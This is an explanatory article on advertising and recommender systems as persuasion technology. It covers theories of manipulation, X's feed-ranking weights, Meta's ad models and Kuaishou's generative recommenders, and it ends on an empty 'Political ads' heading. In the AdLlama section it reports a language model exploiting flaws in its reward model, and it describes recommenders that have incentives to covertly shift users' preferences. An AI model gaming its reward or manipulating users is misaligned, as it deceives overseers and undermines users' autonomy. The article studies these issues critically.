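# Advertising and recommender systems as commercially funded persuasion capability

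## What does it mean to call advertising and recommendation a persuasion capability?

Most large free online services earn their money from advertising. They sell advertisers the chance to show messages to particular people, and they use software to decide who sees which message. The same companies run recommender systems, which choose and order the items each user sees, such as posts, videos or products. Examples include Facebook's feed, Amazon's product suggestions and Netflix's rows of films. Both kinds of software apply machine learning to records of what people have done to predict, or bring about, what they do next.

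In discussions of AI risk, including the one around Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), some people argue that a powerful AI persuasion tool therefore already exists. Their usual example is Facebook's ranking algorithm, which many leading AI researchers have worked on and whose job, as they see it, is to persuade users to stay on Facebook. A longer version of the argument adds a comparison with consensus-building, which means helping people who disagree find a position or decision that most of them accept. It rests on four premises:

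1. Companies spend very large sums on influencing what people click, buy and watch.
2. The spending has produced a superhuman capability to influence behaviour, though a narrow one (high performance on one kind of task without matching ability elsewhere).
3. AI for consensus-building lags behind.
4. The order of arrival, meaning which of the two capabilities becomes strong and widely used first, matters for manipulation and for collective decisions.

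Each premise needs its own evidence. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, but advertisers could be overpaying for something that barely works, as some critics of the industry think. Consensus-building could lag because it is a harder problem, regardless of funding. People who take AI persuasion seriously also disagree about the stakes. Kokotajlo expected some deterioration in collective reasoning, "but not a massive" amount, while *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) described a worst case in which ideological groups cut themselves off and lose much of their ability to cooperate.

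### What the companies count

Engagement is the measured use of a service, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and return visits. A conversion is the action an advertiser pays for, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app install. The click-through rate is the number of clicks on an ad divided by the number of times the service showed it.

None of these figures measures what an ad or ranking changed. Suppose a shop shows an ad for running shoes to 10,000 people and 120 of them buy. It withholds the ad from another 10,000, picked at random, and 100 of those buy anyway. The shop can report 120 conversions, but the ad's incremental effect is 20 purchases, or 0.2 percentage points. The incremental effect of an ad or ranking is the difference between what people do with it and what they would have done without it. This is an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives different versions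 of a product to different users and compares the results.

Early designers of recommender systems judged them by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual user ratings. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021), drawing on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, recounts how engagement replaced this measure once the internet's business model changed and further gains in accuracy became hard to find. A system can predict which films someone will like without influencing them, but a system judged by engagement scores higher when it changes their behavior so that they stay.

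### Actions, beliefs and preferences

Whether that counts as persuasion depends on how broadly we define the word. Philosophers often reserve it for giving someone reasons to weigh, and a video that starts by itself does not persuade in that sense. The claim about feeds uses the word more broadly, to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion more narrowly, as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, but they drop the usual requirement that somebody intends the change. One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google language model (an AI system trained on text that writes and converses). It convinced the Google engineer Blake Lemoine that it was sentient, which Google did not intend.

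Advertising and recommendation can change people's actions, beliefs or lasting preferences, and these are easy to confuse. An ad for running shoes changes a woman's actions if it leads her to buy them that evening. It changes her beliefs if it convinces her that the shoes prevent knee injuries, even if she never buys them. A year of running videos changes a lasting preference if she starts to care about race times and still cares after deleting the app. Companies log actions automatically, but measuring beliefs requires asking people questions, and measuring lasting preferences requires following people for a long time alongside a comparison group. A large effect on clicks therefore doesn't establish an effect on beliefs or preferences.

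There is still reason to suspect that recommender systems could shift preferences without anyone asking them to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a causal diagram. At each step the system picks a post based on the user's current state and collects a reward if the user engages. If the system maximises only the next reward, it gains nothing from how the user later changes. If it maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, it can gain by changing the user, perhaps into someone more predictable, because each post affects the user's later state and therefore later rewards. The paper calls this an incentive, and stresses that a system can have one without ever acting on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity. Researchers at Berkeley found such shifts in simulated users, but it was still unclear when Burtell and Woodside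 wrote whether real systems produce them.

### Skill and scale

"Superhuman" is similarly ambiguous. A system can be superhuman in skill, meaning that it is more effective per contact than the best human persuaders, or in scale, meaning that it reaches, tests on and adapts to more people than any human organisation could by hand.

In one experiment that Susser and Grimaldi discuss, researchers matched advertisements to people's psychological traits in a campaign that reached over 3.5 million people. The matched ads were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, but they led to a purchase less than 1% of the time. The 50% figure compares one ad with another, so it doesn't show how persuasive either ad is next to a good salesperson.

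Some invented numbers make the point. A salesperson who talks to 20 people a day and sells to one in five makes 1,000 sales in a year of 250 working days. An ad that sells to one person in a thousand makes 3,500 sales from 3.5 million viewers. Per contact the salesperson is 200 times better, and the ad still wins on the total. (Some of those buyers would have bought anyway, on both sides.)

Television also reaches millions of people, but software can tailor and test messages at that scale. A company cannot film a separate celebrity commercial for every customer, but it can have software pick among many versions for each viewer and keep the ones that work. This makes the scale version of the second premise much easier to defend than the skill version. The skill version requires comparing the software with human persuaders, and click and purchase data do not contain that comparison.

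### When influence becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement, or exploiting weaknesses in it. This definition combines ideas that philosophers treat separately, and the same ad can be manipulative under one of them but not another.

Suppose a man looks at a pair of running shoes online and leaves without buying. The next evening he sees an ad for the same pair with the line "Only two left in your size". The stock figure is true, but the system selected that line over "Recommended by experts" because his profile marks him as someone who buys when things are scarce.

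Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. If she points out that summer shoppers stay out longer, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to fire them, she is coercing them, and they know it. If she has no power to carry out the threat, she is manipulating them, because they misunderstand their options. Hiding the influence matters because people can weigh an influence they notice like any other consideration. The man with the shoes knows that he is looking at an ad, and he may guess that the shop remembers him. He probably doesn't know that the wording came from a prediction about his character, and to that extent the ad is manipulative.

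The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that, under the hidden-influence view of manipulation, a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets would also have to explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers guess correctly why the warnings are there, but they would be wrong if the alcohol lobby had paid for them. The hidden-influence view is still used in AI research. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. The view does not easily account for nagging and guilt trips, which most people call manipulative even though they are obvious.

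On another account, influence is manipulative when it bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) gives as its clearest imagined case a subliminal message that makes people go out and buy a drink without thinking, though it says real subliminal advertising almost certainly can't do this. Taken literally, this test doesn't count the shoe ad as manipulation, because the man reads the line and thinks about it, and low stock is a good reason to hurry if he wants the shoes. If the test is widened to cover every non-rational influence, even dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. Some philosophers look for a middle position, in which manipulation uses a person's reasoning but leaves them responding less well to the reasons they have. The shoe ad would then be manipulative if the rush kept him from asking whether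 he needed new shoes at all.

On the third account, which Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, manipulators deceive people or play on their weaknesses. The ad looks worst on this account because the system picked the line based on a predicted weakness. Telling the man so would not change that; many people know they are susceptible to deadlines and buy anyway. The account works well for nagging, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common that makes both of them manipulation.

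Some cases fail every test. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering such targeting. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice would be manipulative, but leave open whether Facebook engaged in it.

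Feeds raise a further difficulty, because nobody may have chosen the influence. An algorithm can try thousands of layouts, notifications and rankings and keep whatever holds attention. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, which would seem to exclude such an algorithm. Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four things to examine, along with incentives, covertness and harm. In their view, a system has intent when its behaviour can be understood as planning towards some objective, though they admit that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) instead proposes attributing intention based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects the designers could have foreseen. Its example is somebody who keeps scrolling against their own wishes and never gets the laundry done. This approach seems more workable, since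 a company that runs A/B tests on watch time knows what it is selecting for.

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar for manipulation than any of the philosophers do. *Recital 29* is aimed at techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and it says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, call AI-personalised ads "not inherently manipulative" if they avoid subliminal, deceptive or exploitative techniques, so the Act would very likely permit the shoe ad.

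### Why measuring influence does not settle whether it is wrong

Measuring the exact incremental effect of an ad or a feed would not settle whether it is ethical. An app that gets patients to take their medicine may be highly effective and unobjectionable. An ad that sells nothing may still be objectionable because it depends on someone having collected personal data, and Susser and Grimaldi note that useless ads can waste people's time and make them distrust sellers. Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm, set out by its own account to target voters' "inner demons". How many votes it moved remains unknown, but Susser and colleagues condemn the practice anyway. They do grant that a person has been manipulated only if the attempt worked, so measurement is still needed to tell whether anyone was.

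Measuring harm also involves value judgements. A claim that a feed harmed someone implies that they would have been better off without it, and Carroll and colleagues ask what "without it" should mean. The comparison could be with a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all, and each choice gives a different effect. Even with the baseline fixed, somebody has to decide whether the change in the user was bad, since a news feed that changes a reader's beliefs may simply have informed them. Treating all deliberate influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn faster would then count as manipulation.

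A platform could rely less on outsiders' values by asking users how much time they want to spend on it next month, ranking with that answer in mind, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues think this idea is promising, but a company that earns money from every extra hour has a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time.

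## How do these systems learn what makes people act?

When someone opens a feed, the software predicts how that person would respond to many possible posts and ads, shows the ones that score best, and records the response. Those records become training data for the next version of the model, and no one has to work out why a post or ad gets a response.

### What happens when someone opens a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusual amount of its recommender system. It released ranking code in 2023 and a rebuilt version on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. On 13 August it added the weights that its live system uses, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. In Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, describes the release as the central code that fetches posts and orders them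 for a particular user.

X (2026) describes the steps in the code's documentation. Suppose a woman who watches a lot of running videos opens the app. The system fetches the list of accounts she follows and her recent activity, such as likes, replies and shares. It then gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from a search across everyone else's posts.

For that search, one neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If her list were (0.9, 0.1), a running post at (0.8, 0.2) would get 0.74 and a cooking post at (0.1, 0.9) would get 0.18. Real lists have hundreds of entries, and training sets their values without anyone deciding what each entry means.

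After removing duplicates, posts she has already seen and posts from people she has blocked, the system passes the rest to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. For each post, the transformer predicts the probability that she will like it, reply to it, copy its link, report it, and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions. The system multiplies each one by a weight and adds them up:

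feed score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

In August the weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Here they are applied to two posts with invented probabilities, a photo from a race and a post claiming that expensive running shoes are a scam:

| Action | Weight | Race photo | "Scam" post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 6% |
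| Reply | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.097** | **0.103** |

The "scam" post ranks higher, although she is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If the weight on replies were 4 instead of 5, the photo would rank higher, scoring 0.087 to the post's 0.073. The model learns the probabilities from data, but X chooses the weights, and a small change in one weight can reverse the order of two posts.

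*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. Many people misunderstood this when the weights came out and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

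The system then adjusts some of the scores. For example, it multiplies the score of a second post from the same author by 0.625, and that of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It selects 50 posts, checks them against X's rules on spam and violence, and shows about 35.

Ads go through a similar process with money added. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, describe how a model at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, takes in data about the user, the ad and the moment and predicts how likely the user is to click and to convert. Meta uses these predictions both to rank ads and to set prices in an auction. For an advertiser who pays per purchase, the basic calculation is:

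ad score = bid × predicted click rate × predicted purchase rate after a click

Suppose advertiser A bids $10 per purchase, and the model predicts that the woman will click A's ad with a probability of 2% and buy after a click with a probability of 5%. Showing the ad is then worth 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = $0.010. Advertiser B bids $20, but its predicted rates are 1% and 4%, so showing its ad is worth 20 × 0.01 × 0.04 = $0.008. A wins with half the bid. Under a second-price rule, a common auction design, A would pay just enough to beat B, which comes to $8 per purchase. (Real auctions often add other terms, for example for the quality of the ad.)

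Errors in these predictions cost money. If the true purchase rate after a click on A's ad were 3%, showing the ad would be worth only $0.006, and the platform should have picked B. An ad also scores higher when it reaches people who are likely to buy, whether or not it causes the purchase.

The software then places the winning ads among the posts. X's version may reorder the posts again so that ads appear only next to content that advertisers accept. The software logs what she does, and each showing becomes a training example with a prediction and an outcome. If the model predicted a 2% chance of a click, the penalty is large if she clicked (−ln 0.02, or about 3.9) and tiny if she didn't (−ln 0.98, or about 0.02). Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Meta trains its largest ads model continuously, so today's clicks soon affect what other people see.

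### Millions of users in one experiment

Logs only cover items that earlier versions of the system selected, so companies also run A/B tests and deliberately show some items whose appeal is uncertain.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, routinely tests changes this way. To evaluate a new method of ordering videos, *DIRECTOR* (2026) compared two groups, each with 10% of the traffic on Kuaishou's main app, for seven days. The two groups' systems differed only in the ordering method. Kuaishou can measure very small differences because its feeds have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) treats a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant.

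Large platforms can detect much smaller improvements than a company with a mailing list can. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 5 million views in each group to reliably detect a rise in click-through rate from 3% to 3.03%. A marketer who splits 10,000 addresses in half can reliably detect only a rise from 3% to about 4%. A large platform can therefore find and keep a hundred improvements that are each too small for the marketer to detect.

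Some of these tests concern people who aren't using the app. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a new model for choosing which videos Kuaishou mentions in push notifications. The model raised clicks on notifications by 0.998%, time in the app by 0.095% and the number of daily users by 0.126% compared with the previous system. With a base of 400 million daily users, the last increase would mean about 500,000 more people opening the app each day.

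Exploration means showing items to learn how people respond to them. A new post by an unknown author has no record, so a system that always picked the safest prediction might never show it and so never get data on whether people like it. In the August code, X could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed. The code also contained a more elaborate method, called a multi-armed bandit, which was switched off by default. It would favor posts that might plausibly turn out to be very popular, including posts it has little data on, and become more selective as responses come in.

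X also keeps changing the weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted this after the 2023 release and says that platforms in general do the same. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the code by an X user called Mick, lists the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each made the weight exactly 10% larger in size, which suggests that someone at X adjusted it by hand, perhaps between tests.

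A human marketer usually starts with a theory, for instance that runners worry about injuries, writes a few ads based on it, and sees which sells best. A good marketer can explain the theory to a colleague and try it again in a shop or a radio campaign. The software needs no theory to make a separate prediction for every person and every ad, and it can keep testing tiny changes indefinitely. But what it learns consists mostly of numbers tied to particular users, items and screens, and those do not transfer to a conversation or a negotiation, which is much of the reason to call the capability narrow.

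People still do much of the work. Engineers design the versions compared in an A/B test, managers decide whether to measure time spent or purchases, and advertisers make most of the ads.

### Meta's models for ads

Meta's largest advertising model is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. Meta trains it on the content of ads and on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts, to improve predictions of what they will do next. GEM does not write ads, despite its name. Its inputs include facts such as a user's age and location, and the sequence of things the user has clicked, watched and bought.

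Older models mostly relied on summaries that engineers designed by hand, such as how many sports ads someone had clicked. A sequence of someone's actions keeps their order and timing. Someone who looked at running shoes, then a marathon's website, then running shoes again in quick succession is probably closer to buying than someone who did the same things months apart.

By August 2026, GEM had trillions of parameters, and Meta trained it on several thousand GPUs, having quadrupled the computing used for training in 12 months. GEM's parameter count is hard to compare with a language model's because most of its parameters sit in lookup tables, which hold a short list of numbers for each of a huge number of items and categories. The part of the network that combines those numbers has billions of parameters.

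GEM is too large and slow to run every time someone opens Instagram, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns to match both GEM's predictions and the real outcomes. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time the small model learns from them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them with recent data.

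Xiong and colleagues describe another way to rank ads quickly enough, by splitting the work between a large model that processes the user's history in advance and a small one that ranks ads in real time. When somebody does something informative, usually a purchase, the large model compresses a history of up to thousands of actions into 2,048 numbers, which Meta stores. The next time the person opens the app, the small model combines those numbers with recent activity and details of the ads. The large model uses over 45 times as much computing on the user's history as the small one, without delaying the page.

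The paper's main finding is that predictions improve with scale in a regular way, as they do for language models. It measures error by normalised entropy, which is the model's average penalty divided by the penalty for always guessing the average click rate. A value of 1 means that the model is no better than that guess. Over the range tested, the change in error followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing power:

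change in error = −α × log₁₀(computing) + β

Here α is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing and β is a constant. Longer user histories gave the largest gains per unit of computing. In histories of 1,000 actions, an even mix of ad views and conversions worked best, because conversions carry more information than views but are so rare that 1,000 of them go back too far. Extra layers helped much less when the model wasn't given descriptions of the ads' content produced by other AI models, including Meta's Llama language models.

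About half of each improvement in the large model carried over to the small one, so a 0.14% reduction in error became 0.07%. Meta considers even a 0.02% reduction enough to affect revenue. The full two-part system reduced error by about 0.25% and raised conversions by 4.3% on Facebook Feed and Reels. Xiong and colleagues, who work at Meta, value this at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Meta has also built a very large model, the Adaptive Ranking Model, that runs while the user waits. It sends each request to a version suited to that person and situation, and processes the user's history once per request instead of once per ad. Meta says this lets it use around a trillion parameters with a delay of roughly a tenth of a second.

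Meta has reported several gains from these systems, with different amounts of detail about the comparison:

| System | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 (Meta) | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed | Not stated, presumably the system before GEM |
| Two-part model (Xiong and colleagues) | Conversions up 4.3% on Facebook Feed and Reels | Existing production system, in A/B tests |
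| Adaptive Ranking Model, since late 2025 (Meta) | Conversions up 3% and click-through rate up 5% on Instagram, "for targeted users" | Not stated |
| Two-part model with other changes, August 2026 (Meta) | Conversions up 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook | Not stated |

These figures can't be added together, because the two-part model is part of GEM and the August figures are cumulative and include other improvements. The August figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports a larger gain on Facebook from the two-part model alone, perhaps because the paper covers only Feed and Reels. More importantly, every figure compares one version of Meta's ad system with another, so none measures the effect of showing ads compared with showing none.

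Meta says the scaling trend shows no sign of levelling off. But the trend is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing as the last. Even a small gain brings Meta a lot of money, which can justify the extra computing.

### Feeds that a model generates

All the systems described above score a list of candidates. A newer approach, the generative recommender, produces recommendations roughly as a language model produces words. Each video gets a short code, and the model takes the codes of the videos a user has watched and generates the codes of what to show next. Meta's HSTU, a 2024 design that Xiong and colleagues cite, also treats recommendation as a sequence problem, and Kuaishou uses the idea at large scale in a family of models called OneRec.

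The *OneRec Technical Report* compared two versions of OneRec with Kuaishou's existing system, which found and ranked videos in a series of separate stages. OneRec alone increased time in the app by 0.01% on the main Kuaishou app and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version. In the second version, a reward model scored OneRec's proposed videos by how well users were likely to respond, and selected among them. This increased time in the app by 0.54% and 1.24%. Replacing the separate stages with one model therefore made little difference to users' behaviour, and most of the gain came from selecting more strongly for the response that Kuaishou wanted.

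The next version also raised likes, follows and comments. But the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that, in tests on live traffic, views of new videos without a track record fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The system held attention better in the short run but gave much less exposure to the new material it would need to discover what people like next.

In July 2026, Kuaishou tested a way to correct for this over seven days in Brazil, where it operates as Kwai. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) splits the part of the model that produces recommendations into several, including one each for watch time, sharing and new videos, and gives each a quota. Compared with the earlier single-part OneRec, time per device rose by 0.37%, the measure for new videos by 2.09%, and the share of users who came back a week later by 0.19%. By then, OneRec-style retrieval supplied 57% of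 everything the feed showed, although later stages still ranked its suggestions.

Changes to a recommender system can raise purchases much more than viewing time. *OneLoc* (2025) used the same general approach to recommend local businesses' offers in Kuaishou's video feed. In a one-week test on 10% of traffic, it raised the value of sales by 21%, orders by 18% and the number of first-time buyers by 23% compared with the existing multi-stage system. One likely reason is that people already spend many hours on the app and have little time to add, while most rarely buy local offers. A system for local sales may also be easier to improve than a feed that engineers have tuned for years.

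### Training a language model on clicks

The systems described so far select from material that people have made. Meta has also used the response data to train a language model, AdLlama, that writes ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests the model, and calls the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. The paper's authors are all current or former Meta employees.

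AdLlama works inside a Meta tool for advertisers. If a bookshop types "Spend your weekend with a new book!", the tool suggests other wordings. The shop can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the text. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers write several versions of an ad themselves. The researchers looked for pairs of ads that had the same picture and target audience and differed only in the main text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and in each pair they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs, all written by people.

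They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text *y* a score *r*, given the prompt *x*. The difference between two scores determines the probability that one text beats the other:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

For example, if two texts score 1.2 and 0.2, the first has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners get higher probabilities. The researchers also tried to predict each ad's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at telling similar texts apart.

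On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the data is probably part of the problem. An ad with a 3% click-through rate gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 showings, give or take 8, so in some pairs the worse text will have won by luck. A weak signal can still be useful when it comes from millions of comparisons.

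In the final stage, the language model wrote ad texts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model in small steps towards higher scores. The goal was to maximise the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(new model, original model) − α × length(*y*)

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the penalty for moving away. This penalty helps keep the text sensible. The researchers added the length penalty, with strength α, because the model tended to write overly long texts.

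Even so, the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. After a certain amount of training, its scores kept rising while its texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore checked progress against another reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare some of the outputs. They then chose a version from before the quality fell too far.

The test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 a language model trained to imitate selected examples of good ad text. Both models started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small and old by 2026 standards.

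Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as past performance (*p* = 0.03). This is an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand showings. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or twice the estimate. Without the adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%.

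The gain in click-through rate may not all come from better writing. AdLlama users created 18.5% more versions of their ads, about 19.9 per advertiser instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more versions give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise that rate even if the average text were no better.

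The result is good evidence that training on people's responses makes a language model's ads more effective than training it to imitate good ads. The test did not directly compare AdLlama with human copywriters, because no group had only human-written text. The researchers also measured clicks. They would have preferred purchases, which advertisers usually want, but purchases are so much rarer that the data were too noisy to train on.

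AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results, but the researchers suggest also training it on the results of its own ads. It would then learn in a loop, as the feed and the auction do, but it could also test sentences that no advertiser had written.

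## How much does digital advertising change behaviour?

Ad auctions direct ads towards people who are likely to buy, including those who would buy without seeing the ad, so a system can predict purchases very well while causing few of them. Researchers have measured the incremental effects of ads at eBay, on Facebook and in American elections, and most were small.

### Finding buyers and creating them

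Take two people whom a shoe shop could reach with the same ad. Ana put the shoes in her online basket yesterday, and Ben has never heard of the shop. The numbers are invented:

| | Chance of buying without the ad | Chance of buying with the ad | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10.0% | 10.1% | 0.1 points |
| Ben | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |

An auction that ranks by predicted purchase rate uses only the middle column, so it gives Ana a score about 17 times as high as Ben's, even though showing the ad to Ben is five times as likely to cause a purchase. If the shop showed the ad to a thousand people like Ana, its report would list 101 purchases, only one of them caused by the ad. The report for a thousand people like Ben would look much worse, with six purchases, but the ad would have caused five of them.

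A more accurate model can make this problem worse. Meta reports that its newer models increase the number of conversions it credits to its ads, but part of that increase may come from finding more people like Ana. A platform could train a model on the last column instead, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad. The training data would have to come from experiments that withhold ads, and the platform loses revenue on each ad it withholds.

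### When eBay stopped paying for clicks

eBay used to pay search engines for ads that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. The ad often sat just above a free link to the same website. In 2015 the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported what happened when eBay switched these ads off on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine, but kept them on Google for comparison. Almost everyone clicked the free link instead, and eBay recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks.

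eBay also bought ads on searches that didn't mention it, such as searches for a product. To test those, it stopped advertising on Google in a sample of cities and carried on in the others. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), a review of this research, eBay had believed until then that search ads brought in extra sales. The experiment found that they did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on clicks from regular customers, who would have come anyway, and on average the ads lost money.

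eBay is an extreme case because it is famous and ranks high in the free results. When the car-shopping site Edmunds.com ran a similar test, it lost about half of the traffic from ads on its own name. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) summarises later studies of search ads, which also found that the ads bring in some new visitors and divert others from the free links. In one of them, ads took about 38% of a brand's free search traffic.

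### Why an advertiser may never find out

Most advertisers cannot measure the effect of their ads as clearly as eBay did. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 randomised experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on online ads. Although the experiments tracked individual purchases and most reached millions of people, the estimated return on the spending was usually very uncertain.

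The reason is that purchases vary so much. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost $0.14 per person. The average person spent $7 with the retailer over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit, a 25% return on the ads requires an extra $0.35 in sales per person (half of 0.35 is 0.175, which is 25% more than 0.14). The strength of the evidence in an experiment with *N* people in each group is then:

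t = √(*N*/2) × (0.35 / 75)

Researchers usually conclude that ads had an effect when the t-statistic is at least about 2. In this case t is 3.3 with a million people in each group but about 1 with 100,000, so the smaller experiment will probably fail to detect the effect even if the ads are quite profitable.

Even with a million people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for extra sales would run from about $0.14 to $0.56 per person, which corresponds to a return between −49% and +99%. The real experiments were no more precise. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval on the return more than 100 percentage points wide. Distinguishing a 15% return from a 5% loss typically takes hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data.

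Lewis and Rao show that comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can greatly overstate the ad's effect. If an ad costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each purchase it causes, it breaks even when it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people it targets were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, the comparison would make that effect look about 600 times larger than it is.

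Lewis and Rao call this a very modest degree of targeting, but the figure of 600 depends on a large gap of 10 percentage points. If the targeted people were 10% more likely to buy in relative terms, say 1.1% instead of 1%, the gap would be six times the real effect, which is still more than enough to make a failing campaign look successful.

### Comparing 663 experiments with the usual estimates

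Facebook knows far more about its users than a typical advertiser does, so its data are a good test of whether statistical methods can replace experiments. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.4 million people, and Facebook withheld the ads from 10% of them.

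The researchers first measured each campaign's lift, which is the ads' effect as a percentage of what people would have done without them. They then tried to reproduce those results without the control groups, by comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who didn't. They used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's predictions of whether the person would convert. One method, propensity score matching, compares people who had about the same chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, uses models to remove the part of both seeing the ad and buying that the user data can predict.

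| Median lift | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or signing up | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For the final steps, the median estimate from the better of the two methods was nearly five times too high, and the other method's was too high by a factor of about 13. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, also found that such methods often fail. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on who else is bidding at that moment and on Facebook's latest predictions about that person. Platforms typically don't keep a full record of each auction.

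The experiments also found that online ads change behaviour, contrary to sceptics who think the ads do nothing. The researchers measured 1,673 outcomes and found statistically significant increases in 1,160 of them and significant decreases in only 10. But the effects are smaller for actions that require more of the user. At the median, ads led about one viewer in 300 to take an early step such as viewing a page, and one in 5,000 to take a final step such as buying.

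The typical Facebook campaign may have an even smaller effect, because these advertisers had chosen to run experiments and the inclusion rule favoured campaigns with larger lifts. But the experiments could miss purchases in shops, because they relied on tracking code on advertisers' websites and apps, and a 30-day test misses any effect that takes longer to build up.

### Political ads

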